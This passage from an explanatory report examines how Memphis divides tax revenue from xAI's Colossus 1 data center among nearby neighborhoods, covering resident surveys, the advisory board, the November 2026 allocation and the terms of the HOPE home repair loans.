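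Young's ten-year timeline would require much more growth. After the first $3.26 million, the other nine allocations would have to average $10.7 million, which would require about $43 million a year in city tax. At the $2.69 rate, SpaceX would need roughly $5.3 billion of taxable equipment to owe that much. The county appraised the company's properties at $3.5 billion in March 2026. SpaceX would have to reach the higher level soon and keep replacing its servers as they lost taxable value. This is possible given how quickly the company has been building, but much of the construction is in Mississippi and does not add to the city's tax base.

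The total would grow far more slowly if Colossus 1 were the only site and SpaceX never replaced its computers. The yearly amount would settle at just under $1 million, and the total would take about a century to reach $100 million. No one would run the same servers for that long, so in practice the total would never reach that amount.

### The missing 1% rule

Renee Sekander, the mayor's deputy chief of staff, told the council in July 2026 that "there is an ordinance" requiring at least 1% of the money to go to environmental education, the Tri-State Defender reported. The Memphis Flyer took the requirement to be part of the Community Benefits Ordinance. But the published text of Ordinance 5953 contains no 1% rule and does not mention education.

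The council may have added the rule by amendment before the final vote. The published text is a legal notice with a lower serial number than the notice for the council's September 9 agenda, so the city probably posted it earlier, perhaps before the vote on August 19. If so, the law in force could differ from the published version in other ways.

Another possible source of the 1% rule is a separate law, Ordinance 5947, "to Create a Framework for Environmental Reform". The Memphis City Council's September 9 agenda listed it for a final vote. Cooper-Sutton was one of its four sponsors, and she later called for South Memphis residents to get education about air quality. However, the agenda gives only the ordinance's title, and no official has publicly linked it to the 1% rule.

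Whatever its source, the 1% rule involves little money. One percent of the fund is $32,593, and the city budgeted $100,000 for environmental education, which fits Sekander's description of "roughly three times" the minimum. Her comparison also shows that the city applies the 1% to the fund and not to all the tax it collects on AI property. One percent of the full $13 million would be about $130,000, more than the city budgeted.

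## How the $3.26 million was divided

Home repair ranked first in the city's survey of residents and was the largest item in every later spending plan. Most of the disagreement was about the rest of the money. Some residents and council members wanted more of it spent on health and objected to spending it on cleanup and other work they thought the city already owed residents. The final allocation, announced in November 2026, partly addressed both complaints.

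### The survey

Mayor Young's office opened the survey in July 2025, a month before the council passed Ordinance 5953. According to MLK50's *38109 residents asked how to spend money from xAI tax payments* (2025), the choices included home repair, road repair, public safety, community centers and blight remediation (dealing with neglected lots and buildings). Residents could also write in their own ideas. Anyone who gave a ZIP code could take part, but Young said the city would prioritize answers from 38109.

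The survey stayed open for about two months. At the advisory board's first meeting, deputy chief of staff Renee Sekander said about 89% of the replies came from 38109, the Memphis Flyer reported. Respondents' top priorities were home repair, weatherization (sealing and insulating a house) and energy efficiency. They also wanted safer streets and less blight, and some asked for video cameras to help the police catch speeding drivers.

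The city sent out an updated survey in spring 2026, after board members said too few people had been heard from. Councilwoman Pearl Walker had asked the city to reach out to people in the 38116 ZIP code too, because they live within the radius of the Tulane Road data center. The leading answers hardly changed. In July 2026 the city listed them, in order, as home repair and weatherization, public safety and crime prevention, road repairs and infrastructure, and blight. MLK50 reported that environmental health came fifth.

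Reports differ on the number of survey replies. The Memphis Flyer reported 250 from ZIP codes 38109 and 38116, MLK50 reported more than 300 in all, and the Tri-State Defender reported 250 in all, with 75% from the affected communities. These accounts would nearly agree if the city received about 333 replies, 250 of them (75%) from the two ZIP codes, but that is only a guess. It is also unclear whether the figures cover both rounds of the survey.

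The group was small on any of these counts. The zone has about 11,000 homes, so 250 replies is roughly one for every 44 homes. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and some of the data center's firmest opponents may have stayed away. Easter Knox, who lives about two miles from Colossus 1, said she would have to pray about whether to take the survey because it felt "sort of like giving in", according to a 2025 story in the Memphis Flyer. If many of her neighbors felt the same way, the results understate concern about pollution. But home repair led both rounds, which is unsurprising in an area of old houses and low incomes.

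The bigger complaint was about the form. MLK50 reported that the word "health" did not appear on it, so residents who cared most about health had to write that in. Environmental health came fifth, but it would probably have ranked higher as a printed choice because people are more likely to pick an answer they can see. How much higher is unknown. In the 2026 round, respondents used the comments to ask for air monitoring, environmental testing, help with health effects and compensation for exposure to pollution.

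Some residents suspected that the mayor's office had steered the result toward services the city already provided. KeShaun Pearson, who chaired the advisory board, said the survey's design favored "the mayor's priorities." Pearson also directs Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP), which ran a separate survey with Young, Gifted & Green and Protect Our Aquifer. In that survey, 85% of residents raised concerns about matters such as air monitoring and water recycling.

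The groups' survey is better evidence of what worried people than of how they wanted to spend the money. Residents closest to the data center most often requested local jobs and training, according to Kelsey Huse, the advisory board's vice chair. So health care was not the top request for the fund in the critics' survey either.

### The advisory board's 11 recommendations

The city set up the Advisory Board Related to Public Use Funds from AI Properties to turn these answers into recommendations. Six of its nine members were city officials: council members Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, Rhonda Logan and Pearl Walker, the chief financial officer, the director of general services, and Sekander. The others were Pearson, Huse and Kimberly Dobbins. The members elected Pearson and Huse, both critics of the data center, to lead the board.

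The board spent much of its time arguing about the survey. Pearson called it "woefully horrible" because it gave residents only short phrases to rank and didn't explain how the tax money would be paid out. Huse wanted to combine the city's results with those of the community groups before anyone used them to justify spending. Sekander replied that discussing the survey further would delay money that residents badly needed. She said the board's job was to turn residents' concerns into eligible, affordable projects.

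Huse also pointed out that the ordinance doesn't define the impacts the fund is meant to address. The City of Memphis set the money aside "as a way to address any impacts" on the areas near AI property. Health spending is easiest to justify if the purpose is to make up for pollution, while home repair is a sensible place to start if the purpose is to improve poor neighborhoods that happen to be near a data center. The wording supports either purpose, and the council did not choose between them when it passed the law.

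The board settled on 11 priorities, LaGrone reported. It recommended the most money, up to $1 million, for a "pre-weatherization" program that would inspect houses, make critical repairs, remove mold and improve indoor air. The Memphis Flyer's *AI public fund recommendations headed to City Council* reported that the board also wanted money for health care organizations to provide preventive and respiratory care. Pearson considered the recommendations comprehensive, but said no amount of money would make up for the harm xAI had done.

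Some residents thought the list was too long to be useful. Glenda Hicks, a community advocate, told officials they could have narrowed it to the issues residents cared about most and put health care first. The council accepted the recommendations on June 23, 2026, according to Govly's meeting summary, *Memphis City Council* (2026). This committed the council to very little, since Walker had told residents the city would not necessarily carry out everything on the list.

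The mayor's office may not have thought the list applied to the first year's money. On July 21, Young told the council that he had held back his plan for that money because a committee was studying how to use the tax from fiscal year 2027. If he meant the advisory board, he thought it was advising on the next fund. Residents and reporters had understood the board's work to be about the $3 million already available.

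### The July proposal and the November allocation

Sekander presented the administration's plan to a council committee on July 21, and the full council still had to approve it by resolution. The table compares that plan, as the Tri-State Defender reported it, with the allocation Tom's Hardware listed in November.

| Item | July 21 proposal | November allocation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home repair | $1,400,000 | $2,000,000 | +$600,000 |
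| Grants for public safety, youth and other community programs | $400,000 | $309,282 | −$90,718 |
| Paid neighborhood cleanup | $500,000 | $250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Board-ups and demolition of vacant buildings | $330,000 | $250,000 | −$80,000 |
| Illegal dumping and other blight | $334,000 | $150,000 | −$184,000 |
| Cooling and air quality devices | $20,000 | $125,000 | +$105,000 |
| Environmental education | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
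| Environmental testing and reporting | $100,000 | Not listed | −$100,000 |
| Grants to health care organizations | $0 | $50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Memphis City Beautiful cleanup | $75,000 | $25,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,259,000** | **$3,259,282** | **+$282** |

The $282 difference probably comes from rounding in the July figures. The row for illegal dumping and other blight combines two descriptions, "illegal dumping cleanup" in July and "blight mitigation and remediation" in November, which appear to refer to the same work.

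Home repair's share of the fund rose from 43% to 61%. The final amount, $2 million, is twice the maximum the advisory board had recommended for its repair program. The largest cut was to cleanup, demolition and blight work. The four items in that group, including Memphis City Beautiful, fell from a combined $1,239,000 to $675,000, or from 38% of the fund to 21%.

Roads got nothing in either version, although residents had ranked them third. In summer 2025, Young had named roads and sidewalks among the uses of the money, according to The Center Square. Leaving them out is easy to defend, since maintaining streets is a basic city duty and some residents had objected to using the fund for it.

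The cut to paid cleanup is harder to reconcile with the community groups' survey, in which jobs were the top request. Of all the items, paid cleanup would have created jobs most directly. The July plan would have spent 85% of its cleanup money, or $425,000, on labor within the ZIP code. At the same percentage, the November amount would pay for $212,500 of local work. Some of the $309,282 in community grants can go to workforce programs, which may make up part of the difference.

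The council presumably approved the final version between July 21 and the announcement in mid-November. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Hackett gives the date or vote count, or names anyone who asked for the changes. Several of the changes, particularly the new money for health care groups and the smaller amounts for cleanup, match criticism that council members made in July. Members may have insisted on these changes, or the mayor's office may have revised its own plan after hearing the complaints.

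### The missing $100,000 for environmental testing

Accounts differ on whether the final list includes environmental testing. Tom's Hardware does not include it in its breakdown. Hackett, quoting the city's website on November 17, lists "Environmental Monitoring and Reporting" among the projects still to come and describes it as an addition to Shelby County's air monitoring.

The money for environmental monitoring was most likely cut. The nine amounts in Tom's Hardware's list add up to exactly $3,259,282, which leaves nothing for a tenth item. The city's website lists the same projects as the July proposal, including environmental monitoring but not grants to health care organizations. The simplest explanation is that the city published the new amounts without fully updating its project page.

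The city could still pay for some monitoring from another item or budget. Otherwise, the final plan gives residents air purifiers but no new measurements of outdoor air, which several of them requested in survey comments.

### How much of the money is for health

The dispute over health continued at the July 21 committee meeting. Councilwoman Jerri Green said the plan had $1.5 million for things the city was "already supposed to be doing" and nothing for a specific concern of the community, the Memphis Flyer reported. Cooper-Sutton, who had served on the advisory board, agreed that residents' health should be a priority.

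Sekander answered that several of the proposals would improve health even though their names didn't mention it. Her main example was home repair, which she said improves indoor air and can fix the underlying problem for many people with asthma. Young had made a similar case to WREG a year earlier, saying that lead and other contaminants were making people sick.

How much of the budget goes to health depends almost entirely on whether home repair counts. In the November allocation, health care grants, cooling and air quality devices, and environmental education total $275,000, or about 8% of the fund. Including all home repair raises the share to about 70%. That 70% is too high because homeowners can also use HOPE for fences and exterior paint, but 8% is too low if many of the repairs deal with mold or broken heating.

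Many of the residents who raised health were complaining about pollution from the data center's turbines and from older industry nearby, which Sekander's argument, though reasonable, doesn't address. A new roof can stop the damp that feeds mold, whether or not there is a data center nearby, but it doesn't reduce turbine emissions. Homeowners can reasonably want both repairs and cleaner air, and it is misleading to count money for repairs as a response to complaints about pollution.

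The $50,000 for health care organizations was a small concession. It is 1.5% of the fund, half of what the city is spending on environmental education, and about $4.50 for each home in the zone. The city did find a legal way to spend the money on health care, so lack of authority would be a weak excuse for keeping the amount this low in later years.

### Does the fund pay for services the city already owes?

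Others had made this charge before Green. At the advisory board's first meeting, Cooper-Sutton said that much of what residents asked for was the city's responsibility with or without the AI money. In June, Westwood resident Kimberly Pearson told officials that the city should pay for work on blight and roads out of the taxes people already paid.

The Flyer did not report which items Green counted in her $1.5 million. The closest match is paid cleanup, illegal dumping, vacant buildings and the public safety grants, which together came to $1,564,000 in July, or 48% of the fund. Those four items came to $959,282, or 29%, in the final November budget, so her criticism applies to much less of the money.

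Clearing dumped trash and dealing with dangerous vacant buildings are ordinary city services, and they account for $400,000 of the November total. Paid cleanup jobs reserved for local residents are less ordinary, and not every city provides grants to neighborhood groups for mentoring or food assistance.

Officials mostly responded to a different criticism, that the fund would replace normal city services. Walker had denied that it would, and Young described the blight money as an extension of the city's existing help. Even if the $250,000 for demolition adds to what the city normally spends, Green could still be right, because residents can fairly say that the city should have torn those buildings down years ago with its regular budget.

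Whether the money adds to normal spending or replaces it is a factual question, and anyone with the right records could answer it for each service:

**extra spending = actual spending in the zone − what the city would have spent there without the fund**

Nobody can observe the last term, what the city would have done, so it is usually estimated from what happened in the rest of Memphis. Suppose the city spent $400,000 on vacant buildings in the zone in fiscal year 2026, and in 2027 it cut this spending by 10% everywhere else. Without the fund, the city would probably have spent about $360,000 in the zone. The fund's $250,000 should raise that to $610,000. If the city's records showed a total of only $450,000, then $90,000 of the fund's money would have paid for extra work and $160,000 would have replaced normal spending.

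Comparing only the zone's spending in the two years would give a different answer, because the rise from $400,000 to $450,000 would make it look as if $50,000 of the money was extra. The comparison with other neighborhoods matters most in a year of wider budget cuts, such as fiscal year 2027.

Budget decisions reported so far show that the fund is not the city's only money for this kind of work. On June 23 the council approved $703,675 from Accelerate Memphis, a separate city program, for vehicles and equipment to maintain roads and parks and deal with blight, according to Govly. At the same meeting it accepted a $5.7 million federal grant to reduce lead hazards in homes. Both amounts are citywide, so they don't show how much Memphis normally spends within five miles of Colossus 1.

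The council was already treating the data center's taxes as general money before it passed the ordinance. In June 2025, it cut planned raises for city employees from 5% to 3% and put part of the expected xAI tax into the city's rainy day fund, according to The Daily Memphian's *Council strikes city pay raise compromise* (2025). Nothing was wrong with using the taxes to relieve pressure on the rest of the budget, but the council could do the same with the quarter set aside for the neighborhoods by quietly cutting its other spending on them.

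The risk that the new money will replace existing spending is probably lowest for HOPE, a new program with no earlier budget to cut. The city could still shrink other housing aid in the zone, such as lead removal, and let HOPE take over some of the work. The risk is higher for the community grants. In July, Sekander said the city would run them through Safer Communities, an existing grant program, rather than "reinventing the wheel." That saves on administration and uses an established vetting process. But if Safer Communities then gave less of its regular money to groups in the zone, the new grants would partly replace the old ones.

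Vacant buildings would be the easiest place to check whether the fund is replacing normal city spending. The city's website describes the vacant-buildings project as a way to clear a backlog, so there should already be a list of addresses. Residents could ask how many buildings in the zone the city boarded up or demolished in each of the past three years, how many it handles in fiscal year 2027, and which budget paid for each one. If the number doesn't rise by as much as $250,000 should pay for, and work doesn't slow similarly in other neighborhoods, the fund has replaced some normal spending.

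## How the home repair loans work

HOPE provides households with repairs rather than cash. A city-approved contractor does up to $25,000 of work on the home, according to Centrum.cz's *Muskovo obří AI centrum vydělává miliony*, and the cost becomes a forgivable loan with no interest and no monthly payments. Most owners who stay in the home for three years should pay nothing for the repair.

### Who qualifies

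The home has to be in Investment Zone 1, within five miles of Colossus 1. Homes near the Tulane Road data center are eligible only if they are also within that distance. In July 2026, the Young administration planned to bring the council a separate proposal for the Tulane Road area that fall, the Tri-State Defender reported.

The household must also have a low or moderate income. Housing agencies usually set the limit as a percentage of the metropolitan area's median income, adjusted for household size. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Centrum.cz gives HOPE's percentage. A federally funded city program for older and disabled residents sets its limit at 80%, according to WKNO's *City of Memphis opens applications for free home accessibility program* (2026), but HOPE uses local money and the city could have chosen a different figure.

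The exact income limit may not exclude many people. If the area median is $85,000 for a family of four, an 80% limit would be $68,000 and a 50% limit would be $42,500. The median family in the zone makes around $37,500, so roughly half of the families near Colossus 1, or more, would probably qualify under either limit. The city would have to choose among them in some other way.

### Rental homes

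Tom's Hardware reported that "even renters" can get help, which suggests that a tenant can apply. Centrum.cz reported that rental housing qualifies in some circumstances, which would also be true if only the landlord could apply.

Whoever applies, the landlord would almost certainly have to sign for any loan that comes with a lien, because only the owner can give the city a claim on the house. It is less clear whose income the city checks. If it checks only the tenant's, a wealthy landlord with poor tenants could get a $25,000 roof for free.

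The city could deal with this by requiring landlords to keep the tenant and hold down the rent until the loan is forgiven. Neither news report mentions such a rule. Without one, a landlord could accept the repair, raise the rent by $100 a month and collect an extra $3,600 over the three years. The tenant would have a better home but might not be able to afford it.

### Eligible work

The city's website groups the work under three headings, which Hackett quotes. Tom's Hardware and Centrum.cz list specific repairs, which fit under those headings roughly as follows.

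| Heading | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety repairs | Fix hazards and failing parts of the building so that the home stays habitable | Structural repairs, roof repair or replacement, plumbing, wiring, heating and air conditioning |
| Accessibility improvements | Remove physical barriers and help residents move around safely | Changes for residents with limited mobility |
| Beautification and façade improvements | Improve the home's appearance and deal with visible deterioration | Painting, fencing, landscaping and façade work |

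The first heading is broad. Neither site lists lead removal, but Young named it in 2025 as one use of the money, and lead in a house would ordinarily count as a hazardous condition. Insulation isn't listed either, but residents ranked weatherization alongside home repair in the city's survey, so the city seems unlikely to turn it down.

Exterior work qualifies only under certain conditions, Centrum.cz reported. Some limit makes sense, because $5,000 spent on a fence can't pay for a furnace, but cosmetic and safety repairs can be hard to tell apart. Paint, for example, keeps water out of wooden siding, and old paint on a 1950s house may well contain lead.

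### From application to finished repair

Applicants have to show where they live, what they earn and who owns the home. They would normally do this with a utility bill, pay stubs or benefit letters, and a deed, though the city sets the exact list.

Ownership may be the hardest of these to prove. When a homeowner dies without a will and the family never takes the estate through court, the deed can stay in the dead person's name for decades. A daughter who lives in the house may own it jointly with cousins in other states. The city can't safely take a lien on the whole house until the family sorts out the title, which could take months and require a lawyer.

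Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee a loan. The city also considers household income, the condition of the property, the extent of the repairs and the money available, according to Centrum.cz, which doesn't report how much weight each factor gets. These factors can conflict. For example, a retired owner who lives on $18,000 a year and needs a $9,000 furnace is poorer than a family that makes $36,000 and needs an $18,000 roof, but the family's house may be in worse shape. The city could also replace two such furnaces for the price of the roof.

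The city needs an inspection to judge the house's condition and how much work it needs. An approved contractor then does the repairs. This requirement gives owners some protection against contractors who take a deposit and never do the work, but it also prevents owners from hiring an unapproved contractor who charges less. It is unclear whether owners can choose among the approved firms or the city assigns one.

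Repairs on old houses can also cost more than expected. If a contractor opens up a roof and finds rotten beams, a $24,000 job can become a $29,000 one, $4,000 over the limit. The owner would then have to cover the extra $4,000, accept a smaller repair or hope that the city makes an exception.

### The loan and the lien

The loan is "deferred", so the recipient owes no payments during the three years. An ordinary three-year loan of $18,000 at 8% interest would cost $564 a month. That is 18% of the pre-tax income of a family making $37,500 a year, and many families at that income couldn't get such a loan.

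Tom's Hardware reported that the city records any lien only after the contractor has finished. This protects the household if the contractor abandons the job, because the city has not yet put a claim on the house for unfinished work. The final cost is also known by then. The article's phrase "any required lien" suggests that some loans won't have one.

When a house is sold, the buyer's title company checks who has claims on the property and will find a recorded lien. The buyer will normally insist on clearing it before the sale closes, so the city would be repaid from the sale price, after any older mortgage. An owner who stays in the house may hardly notice the lien. The main exception is refinancing, because a new mortgage lender wants to be repaid before the city and would probably need the city's agreement.

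The three years seem to start when the city records the lien, not when the household applies. If the city approved an application in January 2027 and recorded the lien that August, the owner would have to wait until August 2030.

Forgiveness probably requires borrowers to stay in the home, as it did in the July draft. Such a rule can't apply to landlords in the same way, since they don't live in the houses they rent out.

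The death of a recipient is a harder case, and it is likely to come up because the program will attract many older owners. According to U.S. life tables, an 80-year-old has roughly a one in six chance of dying within three years. The city could forgive the loan at death, let a relative who moves in take it over, or collect from the estate. Families would benefit from asking which rule applies before they sign.

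### An $18,000 roof

Suppose the contractor finishes an $18,000 roof replacement on June 1, 2027, and the city records the lien that day. If the owner stays and meets the other conditions, they pay nothing, and on June 1, 2030, the city forgives the $18,000 and should release the lien. The owner should check that the county has recorded the release, because an old lien can delay a sale years later even if nobody owes anything.

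Another owner sells on February 1, 2029, after 20 months. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Centrum.cz reports whether someone who leaves early repays all of the loan or only part, a difference of up to $10,000.

| How the city forgives the loan | Forgiven after 20 months | Owed at the sale |
|---|---|---|
| All at once after three years | $0 | $18,000 |
| One third at the end of each year | $6,000 | $12,000 |
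| An equal share each month | $10,000 | $8,000 |

"Forgiven after three years" most naturally means the whole loan is forgiven at once, so a cautious owner would plan to repay the full $18,000. If the house sold for $90,000 and the owner still owed $40,000 on the mortgage, the owner would have $50,000 left before selling costs. Repaying the city in full would reduce that to $32,000. If the loan were instead forgiven monthly, the owner would have $42,000 left.

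Full repayment would give this owner a strong reason to wait. Staying another 16 months would save $18,000, or $1,125 a month, a lot to give up for someone who needs to move for a job or to be near family. Even so, the loan wouldn't be a bad deal, because the owner would have had a sound roof and 20 months of free credit, and a buyer would probably pay more for a house that doesn't need a new roof.

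### What changed after the July draft

The city's first proposal had larger loans that took longer to be forgiven. In July the Young administration proposed lending each household up to $30,000, also without interest, and forgiving the loan after five years of continued residence. The Tri-State Defender described that plan as help for homeowners, so the city may have added rental housing later.

| | July 2026 draft | November 2026 terms |
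|---|---|---|
| Most a household can get | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Interest | None | None |
| Time until forgiveness | 5 years | 3 years |
| Who can get help | Homeowners | Homeowners and, in some cases, renters |
| Loans of the maximum size per $1 million | 33 | 40 |
| Owed on an $18,000 roof after 20 months, if the city forgives an equal share each month | $12,000 | $8,000 |

Most applicants are probably better off with the November terms. The lower maximum doesn't affect anyone whose repairs cost $25,000 or less, and the lien ends two years sooner for everyone. The shorter term helps older owners most. An 80-year-old's chance of dying before the city forgives the loan falls from more than one in four to about one in six.

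The households with the worst houses lose out. An owner who needs $30,000 of work now has to pay $5,000, which is 13% of the zone's median annual income. Some won't be able to, and may get a new roof but still have leaking plumbing.

The lower maximum lets the city spread the money among more households, but the shorter term means it recovers less. Suppose 4% of recipients sell each year and repay in full. Of $2 million in loans, the city would recover about $370,000 under a five-year rule and $230,000 under a three-year rule. The difference of about $140,000 would pay for five or six more maximum-size loans if the city put repayments back into HOPE. That is a modest price for simpler terms, and the city also has two fewer years of liens to track.

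One of the city's stated aims for HOPE is to help residents stay in their communities, and the lien supports this by discouraging people from taking the free repair and selling at a profit. A shorter term weakens that safeguard, but three years is probably long enough to deter most house flippers, who make their money by selling within months.

Until the city forgives the loan, it is a debt secured by the house, and an owner who has to move early could owe money when the house is sold. Deputy chief of staff Renee Sekander was therefore too generous when she told the council in July that recipients were "not taking on new debt." She also said they were building equity by staying, which is fair once the city has forgiven the loan.

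### The ten-day window

The first round of applications ran from November 16 to November 25, 2026, Centrum.cz reported. That gave applicants only eight working days, ending the day before Thanksgiving. By the third day, advocates were calling for an extension, according to Johnson.

Short application windows are not unusual in Memphis. In February 2026 the city gave older and disabled residents only five days to apply for its accessibility program, WKNO reported. But those improvements were free, while HOPE applicants have to decide whether to accept a possible lien on their home, which is the largest asset most of them have. Ten days is a short time to learn about a new program, gather the papers and get advice on the loan.

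The city had some reason to move quickly, since winter was coming and a leaking roof gets worse every month. But waiting another two weeks would have done little harm, because inspections and repairs on this scale take months anyway.

A longer application window would probably have changed who got the loans more than how many the city made, because $2 million is likely to run out either way in a zone with about 11,000 homes. A short window favors people who follow city news, have their documents ready and can apply quickly. Older owners without internet access and families with unsettled deeds are more likely to miss it, and they may well have the worst roofs.

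It is unclear whether the city extended the deadline or how many households applied. The phrase "first round" suggests there will be a second, in which case these questions matter less. The city could also hold back part of the $2 million for people who needed longer to prove they own their homes.

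## How many homes the money can repair, and what repairs achieve

HOPE's $2 million will probably repair about 100 of the roughly 11,000 homes near Colossus 1. If every household got the $25,000 maximum and none of the money went to administration, it would repair 80 homes, or 0.7% of the total. Studies of similar work suggest that repairs can help residents a good deal, but 100 repairs are too few to change health across the area.

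### From 68 homes to 400

The number depends on the average repair and on how much of the budget pays for running the program:

**homes repaired = budget × (1 − overhead share) ÷ average cost per home**

The city has set a maximum repair cost but no average, so other programs are the best guide. Habitat for Humanity of Greater Memphis, a housing charity, spends an average of $10,000 to $13,000 on each older homeowner's house, according to High Ground News' *Habitat for Humanity helps seniors stay safe at home*. Those figures are from 2020, and building costs have risen since. A newer $1 million grant to the same charity is supposed to improve 200 homes, or $5,000 each, according to WKNO's *New housing initiative focuses on aging in place for Shelby County residents*. At that price, most of the work is probably ramps, grab bars and small repairs.

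Other programs spend much more per home. The Local Initiatives Support Corporation (LISC), a national nonprofit that finances housing, has $2 million in federal money to repair at least 72 homes in Memphis, according to the City of Memphis' *Combined Public Notice* (2025). That is up to $27,800 per home, including any overhead. The Detroit Home Repair Fund, which has $20 million from private donors, expects to repair 1,000 homes, at an average of $20,000 each (Outlier Media's *Detroit has made headway on home repair. It's still a $1B problem* (2026)).

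The July plan for the city's cleanup program set aside 15% of its budget for management and administration, the Tri-State Defender reported. That is a reasonable guess for home repair overhead too, since repairs need inspections, title checks and lien paperwork. If the city pays its staff from the regular budget instead, the whole $2 million can go to contractors.

| Average cost per home | Homes repaired, no overhead | Homes repaired, 15% overhead | Share of the zone, 15% overhead |
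|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 80 | 68 | 0.6% |
| $18,000 | 111 | 94 | 0.9% |
| $12,000 | 166 | 141 | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | 400 | 340 | 3.1% |

The estimate in the bottom row is unlikely because HOPE pays for roofs and heating systems, and its applicants live in old houses. At Detroit's average of $20,000 per home, the money would repair 100 homes. The total could reach 150 if many applicants need only one thing fixed, such as a furnace.

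### How much repair the zone needs

There appears to be no published estimate of repair costs for Memphis or for 38109, but figures from elsewhere give a rough range.

*The Real Cost of Home Repairs*, by PolicyMap and the Philadelphia Fed, estimated that more than a third of occupied American homes needed repairs, at an average of $2,920 per home and a national total of $126.9 billion. *Updated Estimates of Home Repair Needs and Costs* (Divringi, 2023) put the total at $149.3 billion for 2022, 18% above the 2018 estimate. At the national rates, about 3,700 of the zone's homes would need repairs costing $10.7 million in total, or $12.6 million after the 18% increase.

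That is almost certainly too low for Southwest Memphis, where the houses are older and the owners poorer than average. The Philadelphia Fed found that repair needs are more common in lower-income households, which accounted for $57.1 billion of the 2022 total. Small leaks become expensive to fix when owners leave them alone, and Ashley Cash, the city's housing director, said in The Daily Memphian's *Memphis housing doesn't help when it comes to extreme temps* (2024) that many residents can't afford regular repairs, especially in older homes.

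Detroit may be a closer match. Outlier Media reported that experts there put the unmet need at more than $1 billion. That is around $4,000 for each of the city's roughly 250,000 occupied homes, including those in good condition. At the same rate, the zone near Colossus 1 would need $44 million. Detroit's houses are even older and its winters are harder, so this estimate may be somewhat high.

HOPE's first $2 million would cover about 16% of the lower estimate and less than 5% of the higher one. At $2 million a year, the city would need between six and 22 years to finish the list, and more houses would be added in the meantime. Still, the budget is large for such a small area by the standards of American cities. It comes to about $180 for each home in HOPE's zone, while Detroit's government is spending a little over $20 million on home repair this fiscal year, or about $80 per occupied home.

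Nationally, one home in 20 needed more than $5,000 of work, which would be 550 homes in the zone. If HOPE mostly repairs homes like these, it could reach nearly a fifth of them in its first round. If the city instead spent the national average of $2,920 per home, it could reach about 680 households and stop many small problems from growing. But it would have to turn away owners who need a new roof, and they have the fewest alternatives. The $25,000 limit suggests that the city chose to help those owners.

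### Other repair programs in Memphis

Residents of the zone can also apply to several citywide or countywide programs. The limits below for the city's gap repairs and the LISC grants come from a page in an unofficial directory, The Grant Map's *Habitat Memphis Aging in Place Program*, so applicants should confirm them.

| Program | Who pays | Most a household can get | Who can apply | Places and waiting |
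|---|---|---|---|---|
| City gap repairs (RRRAP) | Federal housing department and Tennessee Valley Authority | $25,000, forgivable | Low-income owners whose homes are in too poor a condition for other programs | Waiting list; about 41 homes in 2026 with the authority's money |
| Memphis RAMP | Federal housing department | Free accessibility work | Low- and moderate-income owners aged 62 or over, or with a disability | Five-day application window in February 2026 |
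| LISC grants | Federal government | $20,000, not repaid | Older owners with no more than half the area's median income | At least 72 homes over two years |
| 901HELP | City, with LISC as a partner | $25,000, repaid over ten years | Low- and moderate-income owners with a credit score of at least 560 | No fixed window in the 2024 terms |
| Habitat's Aging in Place | A regional Federal Home Loan Bank, among others | Set by Habitat's budget for each home | Low-income owners aged 62 or over | 200 homes from the latest grant; phone line opens periodically |

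The gap repairs are for households that qualify for federally funded weatherization on income but fail the inspection. Weatherization money generally can't replace a failing roof or fix major plumbing, and insulation under a leaking roof is wasted, so the city has to defer these households. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that nationally, more than one in four low-income homeowners who struggled with energy costs needed at least one repair in 2021.

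In January 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority gave Memphis $500,000 for such repairs. Cash told the Tri-State Defender that the grant, combined with other money, should pay to repair about 41 homes and return them to the weatherization program. The first 65 households in the city's repair program had all been deferred. New applicants were to join a waiting list until mid to late 2026, according to The Grant Map's *RRRAP, Residential Repair & Rehab Assistance Pilot*.

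HOPE could do the same. If it pays $12,000 for a roof, the household may then qualify for free insulation from the federal program, which would bring the total work on the house to more than $12,000. For that to happen, the city would have to check HOPE's applicants against its list of deferred homes.

The 901HELP loans have the same $25,000 limit as HOPE and also place a lien on the house, but borrowers have to pay them back. MLGW's *Help for Memphis Homeowners Needing Funds to Repair Their Homes* (2024), a fact sheet from the city's utility, describes the interest rate only as low. If the rate were 3%, an $18,000 roof would cost about $174 a month for ten years, a total of nearly $21,000. 901HELP also excludes people in bankruptcy and generally those whose total debt payments exceed 45% of their income. It is most useful for owners with steady pay who don't get help from HOPE.

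Each program excludes some homeowners. Memphis RAMP requires owners to be current on their mortgage, property taxes, insurance and utilities, WKNO reported. Habitat inspects each house and turns down those it can't make safe within its budget, according to a brochure from Memphis Habitat (2023). An owner in her fifties with bad credit wouldn't qualify for the loan, and she is too young for most of the grants. Outlier Media interviewed a 55-year-old Detroit woman in a similar position who had searched for help for more than a decade. HOPE has no reported age or credit requirement, so it could matter most to owners like her. Shelby County's program lends up to $36,000, but The Grant Map's *Shelby County Home Rehabilitation Program* listed it as closed to applications.

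Demand for repairs far exceeds the help available. Wallington (2026) reported in *Many Memphis homeowners need repairs they can't afford* that assistance programs were struggling to keep up, and described a resident who had lived with a hole in her ceiling for two years. Barbara Britton, who leads Boxtown's neighborhood association, told the Tri-State Defender that many of her elderly neighbors don't use computers and often hear about a program after it has closed.

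When Pennsylvania started a home repair program, one county reached its funding limit within hours, and around Pittsburgh only 6% of applicants will get repairs, according to Michigan Public's *Millions of low-cost homes are deteriorating, making the U.S. housing shortage worse* (2024). State lawmakers then declined to renew the funding, leaving 18,000 homeowners on the waiting list. HOPE would have the same acceptance rate if 1,700 households, or about 15% of the homes in the zone, applied for 100 places.

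Even so, HOPE greatly improves the chances of getting a home repair for people near Colossus 1. The LISC money, the Tennessee Valley Authority grant and Habitat's latest grant should together reach about 313 homes. If those homes were spread evenly over the city and county, only about 11 would be in the zone. Poor neighborhoods probably get several times an even share, but that is still well short of 100 homes.

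### Repairs and crime in Philadelphia

Residents ranked public safety second to home repair in the city's survey, and some evidence connects the two. Philadelphia's Basic Systems Repair Program gives low-income owners grants of up to $20,000 for roofs, wiring, plumbing and heating. *Association Between Structural Housing Repairs for Low-Income Homeowners and Neighborhood Crime* (South, MacDonald and Reina, 2021) compared police reports from 2006 to 2013 with the dates of 13,632 repairs. The owners' income averaged $993 a month. Adjusted for inflation, the $20,000 limit was worth somewhat more in those years than HOPE's $25,000 is now.

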